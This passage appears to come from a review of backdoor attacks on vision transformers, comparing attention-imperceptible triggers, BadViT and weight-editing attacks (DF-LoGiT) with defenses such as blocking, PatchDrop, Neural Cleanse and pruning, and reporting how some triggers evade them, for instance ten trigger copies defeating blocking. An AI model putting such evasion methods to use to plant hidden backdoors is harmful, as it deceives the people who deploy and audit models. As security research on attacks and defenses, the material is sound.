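| GTSRB | 48.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 89.1% | 96.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 48.9% | 90.9% | 96.4% |

Drawing attention raised ASR on all four datasets, but by only 3 to 7 points. The ceiling effect explains only part of the difference between the two goals. On the logistic scale, resembling the target class raised ASR by 2.3 to 2.7, and drawing attention raised it by a further 0.6 to 1.1. The table does not include a trigger tuned only to draw attention, which might have done better than these small gains suggest.

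### High success without an attention peak

Wang, Wang and Jing took the opposite approach in *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2025). According to Liu and colleagues, the attack places a faint trigger in regions the model already focuses on, so that the attention map has no new peak.

Liu and colleagues trained the model and the trigger together, with a penalty for any difference between the attention maps of clean and triggered images. They compared the result with older attacks on ViT-Base. The last four columns give the L2 distance between the two maps:

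| Attack | ASR on the four datasets | Ten ImageNet classes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' trigger | 98.7% to 100% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| BadNets, one cell | 97.8% to 99.9% | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| WaNet | 92.4% to 99.8% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| BadViT | 99.9% to 100% | 3.7 | 8.9 | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| DBIA | 100% | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.2 | 17.6 |

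The ASRs are almost the same, although the distances differ by a factor of more than 100. On CIFAR-10, even an ordinary BadNets patch, with an ASR of 99.7%, changed the map less than the trigger Liu and colleagues designed for this purpose. BadViT changed the map 36 times as much as BadNets on that dataset, but its ASR was only 0.3 points higher.

A backdoor in a transformer therefore doesn't need concentrated attention, at least as measured by maps averaged over heads. This is consistent with the BadViT results, which show an advantage when training is short and poisoned images are few. Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% to 2% of the images, trained for many more epochs and controlled the whole training process. An attacker who can only supply data can't add a penalty on the victim model's attention.

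Hiding the trigger also weakens the attack. In a test on ViT-Tiny, Liu and colleagues increased the penalties for changes to the attention map and for visible changes to the picture. ASR fell from 99.7% at the weakest settings to 10.8% at the strongest, about what chance would give with ten classes. Both penalties were higher at the strongest settings, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the attention penalty alone.

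### A backdoor written into the weights

*DF-LoGiT* describes an attack in which the attacker edits a small fraction of a released transformer's weights, without training or using any images. With a single trigger patch, the attack success rate was 99.9% on DeiT-Tiny and 100% on DeiT-Small and ViT-Base, while clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

The attack still depends on concentrated attention in the first layer, where its edits create a strong peak. The CLS token then carries the signal to the last layer, so no further peak is needed. Karayalçin and colleagues found that fixed-pattern triggers normally reach the CLS token late, but this attack's success shows that the architecture also lets patch triggers reach it early, even if ordinary training doesn't usually produce that route.

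*DF-LoGiT* also tried to transfer a weight-editing attack from CNNs to DeiT-Small. ASR was 0%, and the trigger left almost no detectable trace in the CLS token at any depth. The paper attributes this to self-attention, which mixes the local signal with information from the whole image before the CLS token can collect it. That may be right, but the edits also reduced clean accuracy to 2.1%, so the result is weak evidence of how a working transformer processes a trigger.

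A clearer test used PatchDrop on a version of the backdoor that needs two trigger patches in different places. If PatchDrop replaces a share r of the cells with the dataset's mean color, both patches survive with a probability of about (1 − r)². This predicts an ASR of 81% at r = 10% and 25% at r = 50%. The measured values were 81.1% and 24.6%, so dropping other cells hardly affected this backdoor. Doan and colleagues saw ASR fall much more sharply on their ViT than the loss of a one-cell trigger would explain. That may be due to how their model learned its trigger or how they filled the dropped cells, rather than to a general property of transformers.

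### Which defenses these attacks weaken

Defenses that rely on attention maps are weakest against triggers that leave the map unchanged. The blocking defense, for example, had almost no effect on Liu and colleagues' trigger on ImageNet. An attacker can also defeat blocking without hiding the trigger, by using more copies than one black square can cover. When Liu and colleagues put their trigger in ten cells, ASR after blocking was at least 99.99% on all four datasets.

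PatchDrop and PatchShuffle don't use attention, so a trigger that attracts little of it should gain no protection from them. Liu and colleagues ran the patch processing detector on their own trigger and on BadNets. The true positive rates were:

| Trigger | Ten ImageNet classes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one cell | 0.6% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' trigger, one cell | 31.4% | 8.8% | 73.4% | 0.0% |
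| Liu and colleagues' trigger, ten cells | 1.8% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The detector caught the low-attention trigger more often than the ordinary one on three datasets. Using ten copies of the trigger made it much harder to detect than hiding it from the attention map did.

The low rates for BadNets are surprising, because Doan and colleagues' detector caught 90% to 96% of such images on a ViT. The number of cells dropped may explain the difference. In a related test by Liu and colleagues on ten ImageNet classes, PatchDrop lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 71% and the ASR of BadNets from 99.8% to 58%. If they dropped as many cells in the detector, some clean images would change class very often, which would push the 90th-percentile threshold above the number of changes for most triggered images. Dropping fewer cells might restore the detector's performance on a single patch, but probably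 not on ten copies.

Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger and doesn't use attention either. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ViT-Tiny, it flagged models with BadNets and BadViT backdoors, with anomaly scores of 7.1 and 6.1 against a threshold of 2. It missed WaNet, DBIA and the team's own trigger. DBIA's trigger draws a lot of attention but is nine times as large as one cell, so size seems to affect detection more than attention does. When Yuan and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on BadViT, it gave a score of 2.6 and identified the wrong target class. It also identified the wrong class for the two-patch backdoor in *DF-LoGiT*, and the trigger it reconstructed worked on only 0.03% of images.

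Pruning did poorly against all three attacks, even on the hidden units of the token-wise networks, where it should suit a transformer best. Yuan and colleagues pruned DeiT-Tiny's fully connected layers, and BadViT's ASR stayed above 85% until they had removed 90% of the neurons, at which point clean accuracy dropped sharply. After Fine-Pruning, the two-patch backdoor in *DF-LoGiT* still had an ASR of 92.5%, because the backdoor's neurons are also active on clean images. When Liu and colleagues applied ANP to ViT-Tiny, disabling 10% of the neurons reduced clean accuracy to 27.6% but lowered ASR by only 10.6 points.

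The researchers who designed the attacks also ran all these pruning tests, so they had little reason to tune the defenses carefully. Karayalçin and colleagues' edit, which removes the backdoor direction from the weights without using an attention map, is a more promising candidate for a defense. Testing it on Liu and colleagues' trigger would show whether a backdoor that barely changes the attention map still depends on a single direction in the residual stream.
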